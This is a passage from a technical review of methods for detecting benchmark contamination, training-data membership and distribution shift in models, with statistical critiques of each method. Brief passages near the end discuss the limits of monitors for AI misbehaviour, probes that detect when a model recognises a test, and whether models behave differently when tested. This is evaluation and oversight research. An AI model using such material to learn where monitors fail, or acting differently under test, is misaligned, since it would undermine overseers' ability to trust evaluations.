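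| Benchmark | False alarms | Members caught by best published method | Members caught blind | Clues in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% | Dates and vocabulary |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% | Format of the preface |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% | Unusual characters |
| arXiv, February against March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% | Words for current topics |

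On WikiMIA, checking only whether the latest date in each text fell before 2023 identified 52.3% of members, the texts that were in the training data. A classifier using word counts identified the rest.

To prevent this problem, the Gutenberg benchmark used only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But the members were added to the Project Gutenberg website before February 2019 and the non-members later, and in between the site changed details of its standard preface, such as the ending of a link from ".htm" to ".html". This clue came from how the data was collected, much like the blank lines that identified DCLM-Baseline. Even without the preface and formatting, 16.6% of members could be identified from the words of the books.

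The comparison is a little unfair because the blind classifiers were trained on labelled members and non-members, while many of the published methods were not. This hardly affects the criticism, because if the text alone reveals membership, a good score on the benchmark is no evidence that a method extracted anything from the model. However, it doesn't follow that every such method relied on dates.

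Researchers still use the old benchmarks because there are few alternatives for closed models. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give this reason for testing on WikiMIA in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, though they acknowledge the date problem. They also built a harder version, in which members and non-members are old and new versions of the same article summaries. This removes most differences in topic, although a newer version may still mention newer events.

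### Splitting a training run in two

Das and colleagues recommended testing on models whose developers had split the data at random, as the makers of the Pile did. But even random splits can be flawed, because people often removed duplicates from only one side, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench*. Two copies of a rare document both survive if they land in a test set that is only compared with the training set, but one is removed if they land in a training set that is itself deduplicated. The two sides then differ slightly. Wang and colleagues cite a word-count classifier that reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one version of the Pile split without access to any model.

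Their solution uses the order of training. Developers shuffle the data before they start, so the texts before any given step are a random sample of the same material as the texts after it. Wang and colleagues took the version of each Pythia model saved at step 97,000. Members came from the steps before it and non-members from the next 1,500. They did the same with OLMo 7B at step 400,000, and in both cases stayed within the first pass through the data. These are the AUROCs on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

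| | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | OLMo, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Blind classifiers | 0.490–0.505 | 0.491–0.496 |
| Published methods | 0.487–0.513 | 0.490–0.521 |

None of the published methods did significantly better than guessing (standard error about 0.013). The blind classifiers also failed, as expected on a clean split.

This is good evidence that low-compute scores based on loss can't detect a single exposure in models of this size, but it doesn't rule out that membership leaves some trace. The benchmark left out comparison with a separate reference model, which had worked best for Duan and colleagues, and included no method that uses activations. Wang and colleagues note that a 2026 study by Hayes and co-workers succeeded by training many reference models, which took too much compute to repeat. A popular test question may also appear on hundreds of websites,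 so the model may see it many times.

### Trained on without being memorised

In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) fine-tuned Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters on questions from three benchmarks. The training data included one random group of questions once, five or ten times and excluded another random group, so dates and style could not distinguish the two groups.

The main subject was a detector called CDD, which needs only a model's outputs. It rests on the idea that a model that has memorised an answer will keep producing it. CDD first generates one output s₀ by always choosing the most likely token, then 50 outputs s_i with some randomness, and computes

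peakedness = (1/50) Σ_i 1[edit distance(s_i, s₀) ≤ 0.05 × l],

where l is the length of the longest output. This is the share of random outputs that are nearly identical to the first. The table gives the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for the largest model after three passes through the training data. Guessing would give 50%, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

| Training method | Copies of each question | CDD | Perplexity |
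|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter (0.2% of parameters) | 1 | 50% | 58% |
| Small adapter | 10 | 51% | 78% |
| All parameters | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| All parameters | 5 | 51% | 100% |
| All parameters | 10 | 96% | 100% |

CDD worked only when the model reproduced the answers nearly word for word. Before that, perplexity could identify the training questions, so the model had clearly learned from them, but its outputs varied as much as they did for new questions. Changing CDD's settings did not help.

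The low perplexity scores deserve some caution. Sela chose the best threshold for each method after seeing the results. With 100 questions of each kind, this would raise even a useless score to about 54% on average, which is too little to explain 78% or 100%. The models are also very small by current standards, and CDD's inventors had reported good results with 7-billion-parameter models, which memorise more easily. Still, when CDD finds no contamination, that is weak evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

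### Do examples in the prompt help?

Another method gives up on single items and scores whole datasets. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the fact that a few examples usually help a model to predict more text of the same kind. If the model already knows that kind of text well, they argue, the examples add little and may disturb what it has memorised. Their method, CoDeC, computes

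Δ(x) = log-probability of x after another item from the dataset − log-probability of x alone,

averaged over the tokens of x. The dataset's score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. If an extra example lowers the model's confidence on 85 of 100 questions, the score is 85%.

On models with known training data, CoDeC separated datasets in the training data from others with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for raw loss. However, the unseen datasets were published after the model's cutoff, so the two groups again differed in age and type of text. Fine-tuning gives better evidence. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on any of the datasets, that dataset's score rose above 90%. The dataset was the same before and after, so its age can't explain the rise.

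But the score reflects familiarity with the source. After a model was fine-tuned on some questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its score was also high on MMLU questions it had never seen. OLMo 7B's scores during pretraining are also consistent with this. They rose sharply for its training datasets within the first 10,000 of 477,000 steps, when the model had been trained on only about 2% of its data and probably not yet on most of the texts used for scoring.

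CoDeC therefore answers the first of the two questions. Zawalski and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. They treat scores above 80% as a red flag and advise comparing several models on the same dataset, since very varied datasets can reach 60% without any contamination. The score can still be useful to readers of benchmark results, because a model trained on thousands of imitation MMLU questions has an advantage on MMLU even if it never saw a real one.

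### Following an answer through the layers

All the methods so far use a model's outputs or the probabilities it assigns to tokens. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, look inside the model instead. They suspect that a model recalling an answer settles on it in earlier layers than a model working it out. Their detector is for maths problems with numerical answers and works as follows:

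1. Give the model the problem, followed by the word "Answer:", and record the activations at the position where the answer would begin.
2. Apply the model's final step, which turns activations into token probabilities, to the activations of every layer l. This technique is known as the *logit lens*.
3. Keep only the ten digits and rescale their probabilities to sum to one, giving p_l(0) to p_l(9).
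4. Compute the entropy H_l = −Σ_d p_l(d) log p_l(d), which is low when one digit dominates, and the highest probability m_l.
5. Add the change in each of these 12 numbers since the previous layer, which makes 24 numbers per layer.
6. Train a small neural network with about 79,000 parameters to classify the resulting table as contaminated or clean.

For example, the model has settled early if the digit 7 has a probability of 0.8 from the tenth layer onwards, and late if all the digits stay near 0.1 until the last few layers.

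The detector's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it caught 95.6% of contaminated problems and wrongly flagged 5.6% of clean ones. It caught 63.1% of contaminated problems after another model reworded them and 20.0% after they were translated into French. The detection rate from checking whether the model could complete a problem's text word for word fell to 16.7% on the reworded problems.

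The labels are the weak point. The contaminated problems came from the MATH-500 benchmark and the 1983 to 2024 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The clean ones came from the 2025 AIME and two other benchmarks released after the models. As in WikiMIA, the two sets differ in date, but here they also draw on different benchmarks. If one set has easier problems, or answers of a different form, the digits will follow a different path through the layers for reasons unrelated to memory. He and colleagues also kept a problem in the contaminated set only if the model could complete its text exactly, so they tested the detector on memorised items. Sela's results suggest that items a model trained on but did not memorise are harder to detect.

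In a second experiment, the researchers froze the detector and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 32 passes on problems that the detector had mostly called clean. The share flagged rose from 2.2% to 14.9% with a small adapter and to 45.1% with the largest. Because the problems stayed the same, differences in date and style between benchmarks can't explain the increase. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison model fine-tuned on *other* problems of the same kind, because CoDeC's MMLU result shows that familiarity can spread to unseen items. Even after this heavy training, when the model could complete 78.5% of the problems exactly, the detector missed over half of them.

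Two further results support the method less than they seem to. The detector flagged 94.9% of the maths questions in MMLU, and the model answered the flagged questions much more accurately than the rest. He and colleagues read this as a sign of contamination, but a detector of early answers would also flag easy questions. They also report that a network that averaged the 24 numbers over all layers did no better than guessing, and conclude that the path through the layers matters. But they had already rescaled each number to average zero across the layers, so this network seems to have received only zeros.

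He and colleagues describe the detector's output as diagnostic evidence rather than proof that an item was in the training data, which is about right.

### Contamination during reinforcement learning

Test questions can also enter a model's training at a later stage, such as reinforcement learning on maths problems, where the model writes whole solutions and is rewarded for correct ones. This doesn't directly train the model to predict the text of the problem, so the loss on that text is a less natural clue that the model trained on it. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) look for changes in the activations instead.

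Their method needs no trained classifier. For a question q, another model writes several similar questions, and a version q⁻ of each with a key piece of information blanked out. At every layer, LaRA measures:

- how far the average activation moves when the information disappears, compared with the similar questions: (S₀ − μ_S) / σ_S, where S₀ = ‖h(q) − h(q⁻)‖ and μ_S and σ_S are the mean and standard deviation of the same distance for the similar questions,
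- how closely the direction of that movement matches the average direction for the similar questions, and
- how much the activations vary between paraphrases of q⁻, again compared with the similar questions.

The researchers expect a memorised question to move further, move in a more typical direction and vary less between paraphrases than a clean one. They rescale each measure using known clean questions, reverse the sign of the variation measure, and average all three measures over all layers.

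They tested three open models whose training problems were known. For each model, they used 30 problems from its reinforcement learning data as members and the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME as non-members. The AUROC was 0.80 for LIMR, 0.63 for Eurus and 0.54 for a version of Olmo 3. Perplexity gave AUROCs of 0.73, 0.68 and 0.49, respectively.

How much can 60 problems show? For a method that only guesses, the standard error of the AUROC with m members and n non-members is

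√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)] = √[61 / 10,800] ≈ 0.075.

Guessing would thus score between 0.35 and 0.65 in 95% of such tests. The result for LIMR is well outside this range, but those for Eurus and Olmo are inside it. With so few problems, results at strict thresholds are even less reliable. A 5% false-alarm rate among 30 non-members is one and a half problems, so one odd problem can decide the outcome. One test on Eurus caught 23% of members at that threshold, with a 95% interval from 0% to 92%.

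The members and non-members also differ in date and source, and apparently in difficulty. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Eurus was made from, solved eight of the 30 members within five tries but only one of the 30 AIME problems. A simple check would be to run LaRA on that earlier model. If LaRA separated the two groups there too, reinforcement learning could not be the reason for the separation.

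Gwak and colleagues also ran a check with members and non-members from the same source. They trained Eurus and LIMR further on parts of two other benchmarks and tested whether LaRA could distinguish the included problems from the rest. The AUROC was 0.78 to 0.82 for LIMR and 0.62 to 0.72 for Eurus. This is the best evidence for the method, because neither date nor source should help distinguish the two groups.

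What LaRA detects is less clear. In the paper's analysis of LIMR on the original 60 problems, members moved in a less typical direction than non-members and, after further training, varied more between paraphrases. The combined score relies on the opposite of both patterns, which is hard to reconcile with its AUROC of 0.80.

### Estimating how often a term appeared

Activations can carry a faint trace of when a model learned about a subject, as the experiments with aliases showed. They also seem to reflect how often the training data mentioned it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". For some relations, a single linear formula turns the activation s for the subject into the activation o that produces the answer:

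o ≈ W s + b.

The same W and b, estimated from eight examples, work for most musicians and their instruments. The researchers measured the formula's quality by using it to edit the activation for Miles Davis and counting how often the model then gave another musician's instrument.

Across 24 relations in the open model OLMo-7B, this quality rose with how often the subject and answer occurred together in the training data (a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the count). It was nearly perfect on average once they had occurred together about 2,000 times. The threshold was about 1,100 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and about 4,400 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether the model reached that count early or late in training.

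Merullo and colleagues then estimated frequencies from the quality of the formulas, the model's accuracy, and the probabilities it assigned to the answers. For relations left out of the fitting, the estimate of how often an answer term occurred was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. Estimates from accuracy and probabilities alone were barely better than always guessing the average.

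The calculation partly worked on a model with different training data. When it was fitted on OLMo-7B and tested on GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of answer terms, compared with 31% for guessing the average. When it was fitted on GPT-J and tested on OLMo-7B, the figures were 49% and 41%. Estimates of how often two terms occurred *together* were not much better than guessing the average, even though that count was more strongly linked to the formulas.

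Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. Because errors can be this large, the method is better suited to checking whether a model trained on a lot of text about a field than to counting mentions of one person. It can't determine whether a particular test question was in the training data, since a new question can consist entirely of common terms.

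## Detecting changed data, and what an alarm is worth

Membership inference is about the data a model was trained on. People who run a finished model also need to know whether its inputs still come from the same kind of source as that data. The source may change when a hospital buys a new scanner or a chatbot gains users in another country. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the incoming data a *distribution shift*. If activations carry traces of the source, a change of source should be detectable in them before anyone has checked the outputs for errors.

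### Distance from familiar activations

One kind of detector needs no examples of the new source. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the best-known version for image classifiers. Researchers record the activations of the training images, compute the mean μ_c for each class c, and estimate a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how activations usually vary around those means. For a new input with activations h, they compute the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class:

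D²(h) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Σ⁻¹ scales each difference by the usual variation. Suppose two activations vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that differs from the mean by 2 units on only one activation has a distance of 1 if it is the first and 4 if it is the second. The operator picks a threshold, such as the distance that only 5% of familiar inputs exceed, and treats anything beyond it as foreign.

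The method is still in use. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) finds it competitive on modern image networks, but hard to deploy reliably because it is so sensitive to the shape of the activations. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) added it and perplexity to language models trained to flag bad behaviour by other models. The combination caught, on average, 7 percentage points more of the failures. But the activations for many of the new test sets looked much like those for the training set, probably because a network can stop representing distinctions its training never required.

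In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) develop this into a general objection. A network can tell cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above guessing.

They also measured how much of the error comes from the network and how much from the distance formula. To test the network, they trained a linear classifier on activations from both the familiar and the new images, although a real detector would not have the new images to train on. Even this classifier made errors on the harder datasets, so the activations did not fully separate the two groups. To test the formula, they kept only the directions of variation that worked best for a given new dataset.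 This raised the distance's AUROC by over 10 points on average, but directions that helped with one new dataset hurt with others, so an operator who doesn't know what the new source will be can't choose them in advance. Larger networks reduced both problems but did not eliminate either.

### When foreign inputs are too close

A distance can also rank inputs the wrong way round. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026), the familiar inputs were ordinary tweets and the foreign ones were hateful tweets. Saghir described each tweet with nine numbers that summarise how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644 on new tweets. The distance from the ordinary tweets, computed from the same nine numbers, had an AUROC of 0.444.

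The explanation is that a group can have an unusual average and still sit close to the reference point. Let μ be the mean of the reference tweets, and let ν and C be the mean and covariance of the group being tested. With P for the inverse covariance of the reference tweets (slightly adjusted for stability), the group's average squared distance is

(ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ) + tr(PC).

The first term measures how far the group's centre has moved, and the second how widely its members are scattered. The centre of the hateful tweets was farther away by 0.38, but their scatter was smaller by 2.08, so on average they were closer. When Saghir stretched the points for the hateful tweets until both groups had equal scatter, the AUROC rose to 0.545. The same adjustment made spam harder to detect, because spam messages are more scattered than ordinary ones.

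Reversals were the exception. Spam scored 0.742 before the adjustment, and none of ten further datasets showed a clear reversal, though a separate test on ironic tweets did. The models had at most 4 billion parameters. Message length was also a confounder in this study. Another score, adapted from earlier work, detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length.

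### A classifier for old and new inputs

Once some inputs from the new period have arrived, the operator can train a classifier to tell them from old ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Label the old items 0 and the new items 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
4. Measure its accuracy on the items set aside.
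5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce.

The classifier can use raw inputs or activations. A linear classifier that uses activations is a probe for the period an input came from.

Suppose it is right on 60% of 200 held-out items, half from each period. If nothing had changed, its expected accuracy would be 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035.

The result is therefore 0.10 / 0.035 ≈ 2.8 standard errors above guessing, which would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if we allow a 5% chance of a false alarm, a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% would detect the change about 89% of the time with 200 held-out items, but only about 41% of the time with 50. Although this accuracy is good evidence that something changed, the classifier still assigns four items in ten to the wrong period, so it is poor evidence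 about any single item.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran an early broad comparison of shift detectors. They altered two standard image collections in many ways, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing most of one class, and counted how often each method noticed. The best method overall compared the class probabilities that an ordinary image classifier gave to old and new images:

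| New images available | Shifts detected from class probabilities | Shifts detected by an old-versus-new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 67% |

Some of the alterations were too slight to expect perfect detection. The old-versus-new classifier was at a disadvantage when data was scarce because it had to learn from pixels and needed half of the images for training. A linear classifier on the activations of a trained network has much less to learn, so it should need fewer examples.

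### A new source may do no harm

Rabanser and colleagues also found real shifts that didn't matter. In one collection, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They even found a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, a widely used dataset of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

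A short formula shows why detection and harm can come apart. Let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, and suppose that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. If p(M) is the share of old inputs in M and q(M) the share of new ones, then

drop in accuracy = q(M) − p(M).

A new scanner might change the contrast of every image, so that a classifier could perfectly separate images taken before and after the switch. The model might still err on one image in ten, as it did before. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) uses this possible mismatch between detectable change and accuracy to argue that no monitor that uses only features, without information about where the model errs, can track harm perfectly.

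They tested 16 methods, including one of their own called CALD, on 14 shifts. The models were networks that classify rows of a table, and for images and text the rows held activations from another network. Each method judged batches of 128 inputs, with its threshold set to give 5% false alarms on unchanged data. Here are six of the shifts, with the results for CALD on one of the two networks tested:

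| Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Batches flagged by Mahalanobis distance | Batches flagged by CALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census records | +9.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Response to bank marketing | −4.4 | 95% | 100% |
| Celebrity faces | −4.5 | 100% | 3% |
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | −11.6 | 18% | 99% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 100% | 71% |
| Type of forest | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

The distance method flagged every batch of census records, even though the model had become more accurate. It missed most batches of bird data, where accuracy had dropped by over 11 points. On six of the seven shifts that the study counts as harmless, it flagged at least 88% of batches.

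CALD briefly retrains the last part of the network to keep giving correct answers on a small set of familiar, labelled examples while changing its original answers on the new batch. If the new inputs resemble the familiar ones, these goals conflict and the loss on the labelled examples stays high. An unusually low loss therefore indicates a shift. CALD did better than distance, but it still flagged every bank marketing batch.

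Two details complicate the comparison. The study calls a shift harmful only if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points, so a fall of 4.4 points counts as harmless, though a bank might well consider it harmful. The researchers also tuned one of CALD's settings using known shifts, although they report similar average results with the setting fixed.

In language models, too, the size of a shift does not reliably predict how much performance drops. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned models on real chatbot conversations from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on prompts from another. A judge model compared each answer with that of a model trained on data matching the test prompts. They measured how similar the two sets of prompts were with MAUVE, a score computed from text embeddings. Random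 samples of the same conversations scored 0.96.

| What changed | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Prompts differed less between user groups than over time, but losses were twice as high between groups. Part of this contrast comes from the study design, because the two models in a comparison over time shared many months of training data and so would tend to give similar answers. Within the comparisons over time, larger shifts came with larger losses, so a measure of shift may be more useful for following one kind of change than for comparing different kinds.

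An operator also needs to know what caused the change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data. If patients' average weight appears to double, the clinic may be seeing different patients, or a program may have started recording pounds instead of kilograms. The operator would need to repair a fault, but might need to retrain the model if the patients had changed. Leest and colleagues reproduce each kind of change on older labelled data to estimate its effect on the model. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates.

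Recent monitors therefore tend to test for harm directly. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between models instead of measuring the shift, because shift detectors raise false alarms when a change is harmless. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful only if the model's expected loss rises too far above its normal level, and controls the chance of a false alarm as testing continues. Without that control, a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

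### Knowing the source and choosing the data

Repeated training on machine-written text can degrade a model, so developers might also want to filter training data by its origin. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested classifiers both on identifying a text's source and on judging whether it is fit to train on. The classifiers read text, not another model's activations, but the distinction between the two tasks would also apply to a probe.

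Armstrong tested whether classifiers could identify which of seven language models had written each passage about financial risk. Random guessing would give 14% accuracy. Armstrong then had language models rewrite the passages and tested the same classifiers again.

| Version of the passage | Classifier using word frequencies | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Translated and translated back | 96.7% | 78.7% |
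| Paraphrased | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Rewritten to avoid detection | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% | 9.4% |

The traces were still present after rewriting. A classifier based on short runs of characters, trained with examples of all four kinds of rewriting, was right at least 99.3% of the time. The original classifiers had learned clues that the rewriting changed.

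The classifier still distinguished machine text from human text almost perfectly in every version, with an AUROC above 0.9999. But the human texts were paragraphs from company filings and the machine texts were summaries, so the classifier may have been detecting the kind of document rather than whether a human or a machine wrote it.

Letting a classifier decline to answer helped in most cases. Armstrong counted it as declining when it returned several possible sources or none. It gave a single wrong source only 0.3% of the time for paraphrased text, but 40.8% of the time for text rewritten in the style of company filings. For one of the seven models, the latter rate was 85.7%.

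The second experiment used the classifier to select training data. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote 160 passages, a rule picked 80 of them, and the model trained on those. This happened three times. One rule kept the passages that the source classifier found hardest to attribute to a single known source. Another kept those that a separate language model found least surprising. Armstrong measured the damage by how much the model's perplexity on human-written text rose in each round:

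- 7.37 points with the source rule,
- 7.54 points with the perplexity rule, and
- 7.39 points with a random choice.

The difference between the first two was 0.18 points (95% interval −0.79 to 1.27, p = 0.746), though the rules shared fewer than half of the passages they selected. The perplexity rule was ahead in all five repetitions after the first round, but the lead didn't last.

The experiment therefore did not show that the classifier helped in choosing training data, even though it identified the source of a text almost perfectly. The classifier could still help, because with five repetitions per rule, the experiment would probably have missed a difference much smaller than 1.5 points per round. The experiment also didn't test the more obvious plan of removing machine-written text from a mixed corpus, since every candidate passage was machine-written, by a model that the classifier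 had never been trained to recognise.

### How many alarms are correct?

A shift detector judges a batch, but people often want a verdict on one item, such as a benchmark question or a conversation. How far to trust an alarm then depends heavily on how rare the true cases are. If π is the share of true cases, t the share of them that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate on all other items, then

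share of alarms that are correct = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Take 10,000 items, of which 1% are true cases, and a detector that catches 80% of them:

| | 5% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| True cases caught | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| False alarms | 495 of 9,900 | about 10 of 9,900 |
| Correct alarms | 14% | 89% |

The early-answer detector by He and colleagues, for example, caught 95.6% of contaminated maths problems in one model and wrongly flagged 5.6% of clean ones. About 94% of its alarms would be correct on a benchmark where half of the problems are contaminated, but only about 15% would be correct if 1% are contaminated.

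AUROC hides this, because it ignores how rare the true cases are and averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Consider two invented detectors:

- Detector X gives 80% of true cases a higher score than any other item, and scores the remaining 20% at random. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.
- Detector Y gives 10% of the ordinary items a higher score than any true case, and ranks everything else correctly. Its AUROC is also 0.90.

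An operator using X can catch 80% of true cases with no false alarms. Y can't catch any without wrongly flagging at least 10% of the other items, so if 1% of items are true cases, at most about 9% of Y's alarms are correct.

Raising the threshold has a drawback too, because the detector then misses more true cases. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, a detector that catches 80% of true cases at a 5% false-alarm rate has an AUROC of 0.96. When its threshold is raised until the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it catches only 27%. To catch 80% at that rate, it would need an AUROC of 0.997. This seemingly small difference in AUROC determines whether the detector misses most true cases at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

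### Thresholds on a new source

A false-alarm rate holds only for the kind of item it was measured on. Suppose the detector with an AUROC of 0.96 has its threshold set for 5% false alarms, and a new source then raises every score by one standard deviation, perhaps because its texts are longer. The AUROC within the new source stays the same because the order of the items doesn't change, but the false-alarm rate rises to 26%. If 1% of items are true cases, the share of alarms that are correct drops from 14% to under 4%.

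The probe that labelled reformatted user requests as tests failed in much this way. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that detectors that did well on familiar data did worse on other benchmarks, and that training on more sources did not fully solve the problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes activation probes for Google's models, reports that probes struggle with long or multi-turn conversations.

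Liang and Li extend their guarantee about false alarms to this situation by adding a penalty that grows with the distance between the texts used to set the threshold and the texts the detector is later run on. But an operator who has just encountered a new source rarely knows that distance. The practical solution is to collect ordinary items from the new source and set the threshold again, which takes some time and assumes that somebody can tell which items are ordinary.

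### Why batches are easier to judge

Averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores. If the scores of n items are independent, the standard error of their average shrinks by a factor of √n, so

d′ for batches = √n × d′ for single items.

A detector with a d′ of 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.64 on single items. Averaging its scores over 100 items raises d′ to 5, and the averages for the two kinds of batch hardly overlap. Likewise, a classifier that is wrong about 40% of individual items can give good evidence that two periods differ.

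The calculation assumes that all items in the suspicious batch come from the new source. If only one in ten does, the average moves a tenth as far, and a batch of 100 has a d′ of about 0.5 again. With 1,000 images, the best method in Rabanser and colleagues' study detected 84% of shifts that affected every image, but only 54% of those that affected a tenth of the images.

Items must also be independent. Suppose that the 200 held-out items in the earlier example are messages from 20 users, with ten from each, and that the classifier's successes have a correlation of 0.3 within a user. The 200 messages are then worth only

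200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 54

independent ones, and an accuracy of 60% is 1.5 standard errors above guessing instead of 2.8. The standard error has to reflect the smaller number even if no user's messages appear in both the training and the test items.

A batch result also applies only to the batch as a whole. It can show that this month's prompts differ from last month's, or that a model is unusually familiar with a benchmark, without identifying which prompts are foreign or which questions the model memorised.

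### What to require before acting

Before acting on an alarm, a user should ask for the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, measured on ordinary items from the same source as the flagged item. Measuring it well takes more data than most studies have. If a detector raises no false alarms on n ordinary items, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). A hundred ordinary prompts, a common number in studies of test recognition, can therefore show at best that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no false alarms.

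The user also needs a rough estimate of how common true cases are, and should weigh the result against the cost of a mistake. If an alarm only leads somebody to read a transcript, it may be fine for 14% of alarms to be correct. That would be far too low for accusing a developer of training on test questions. The further evidence to ask for depends on the alarm:

- **Contamination.** The detector should separate questions that the model trained on from others of the same age, source and difficulty, and do better than a blind baseline. Before discounting a benchmark score, one should also check whether the model does worse on new questions of the same kind.
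- **Shift.** Somebody should label a sample of the new inputs and measure the model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest starting with the inputs that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently calls new, and report that this takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there are inputs. Those inputs are the most unusual ones, however, so they may exaggerate the harm. A random sample of 200 would measure an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of about 2 points. It also makes sense to look for a fault in the data pipeline before retraining anything.
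- **Test recognition.** The probe should stay silent on real requests that match the tests in format, topic and length. Even a correct alarm doesn't show that the model behaves differently because of the test. For that, researchers need to repeat the task with the clues removed, or change the relevant activations, with random changes as a control.
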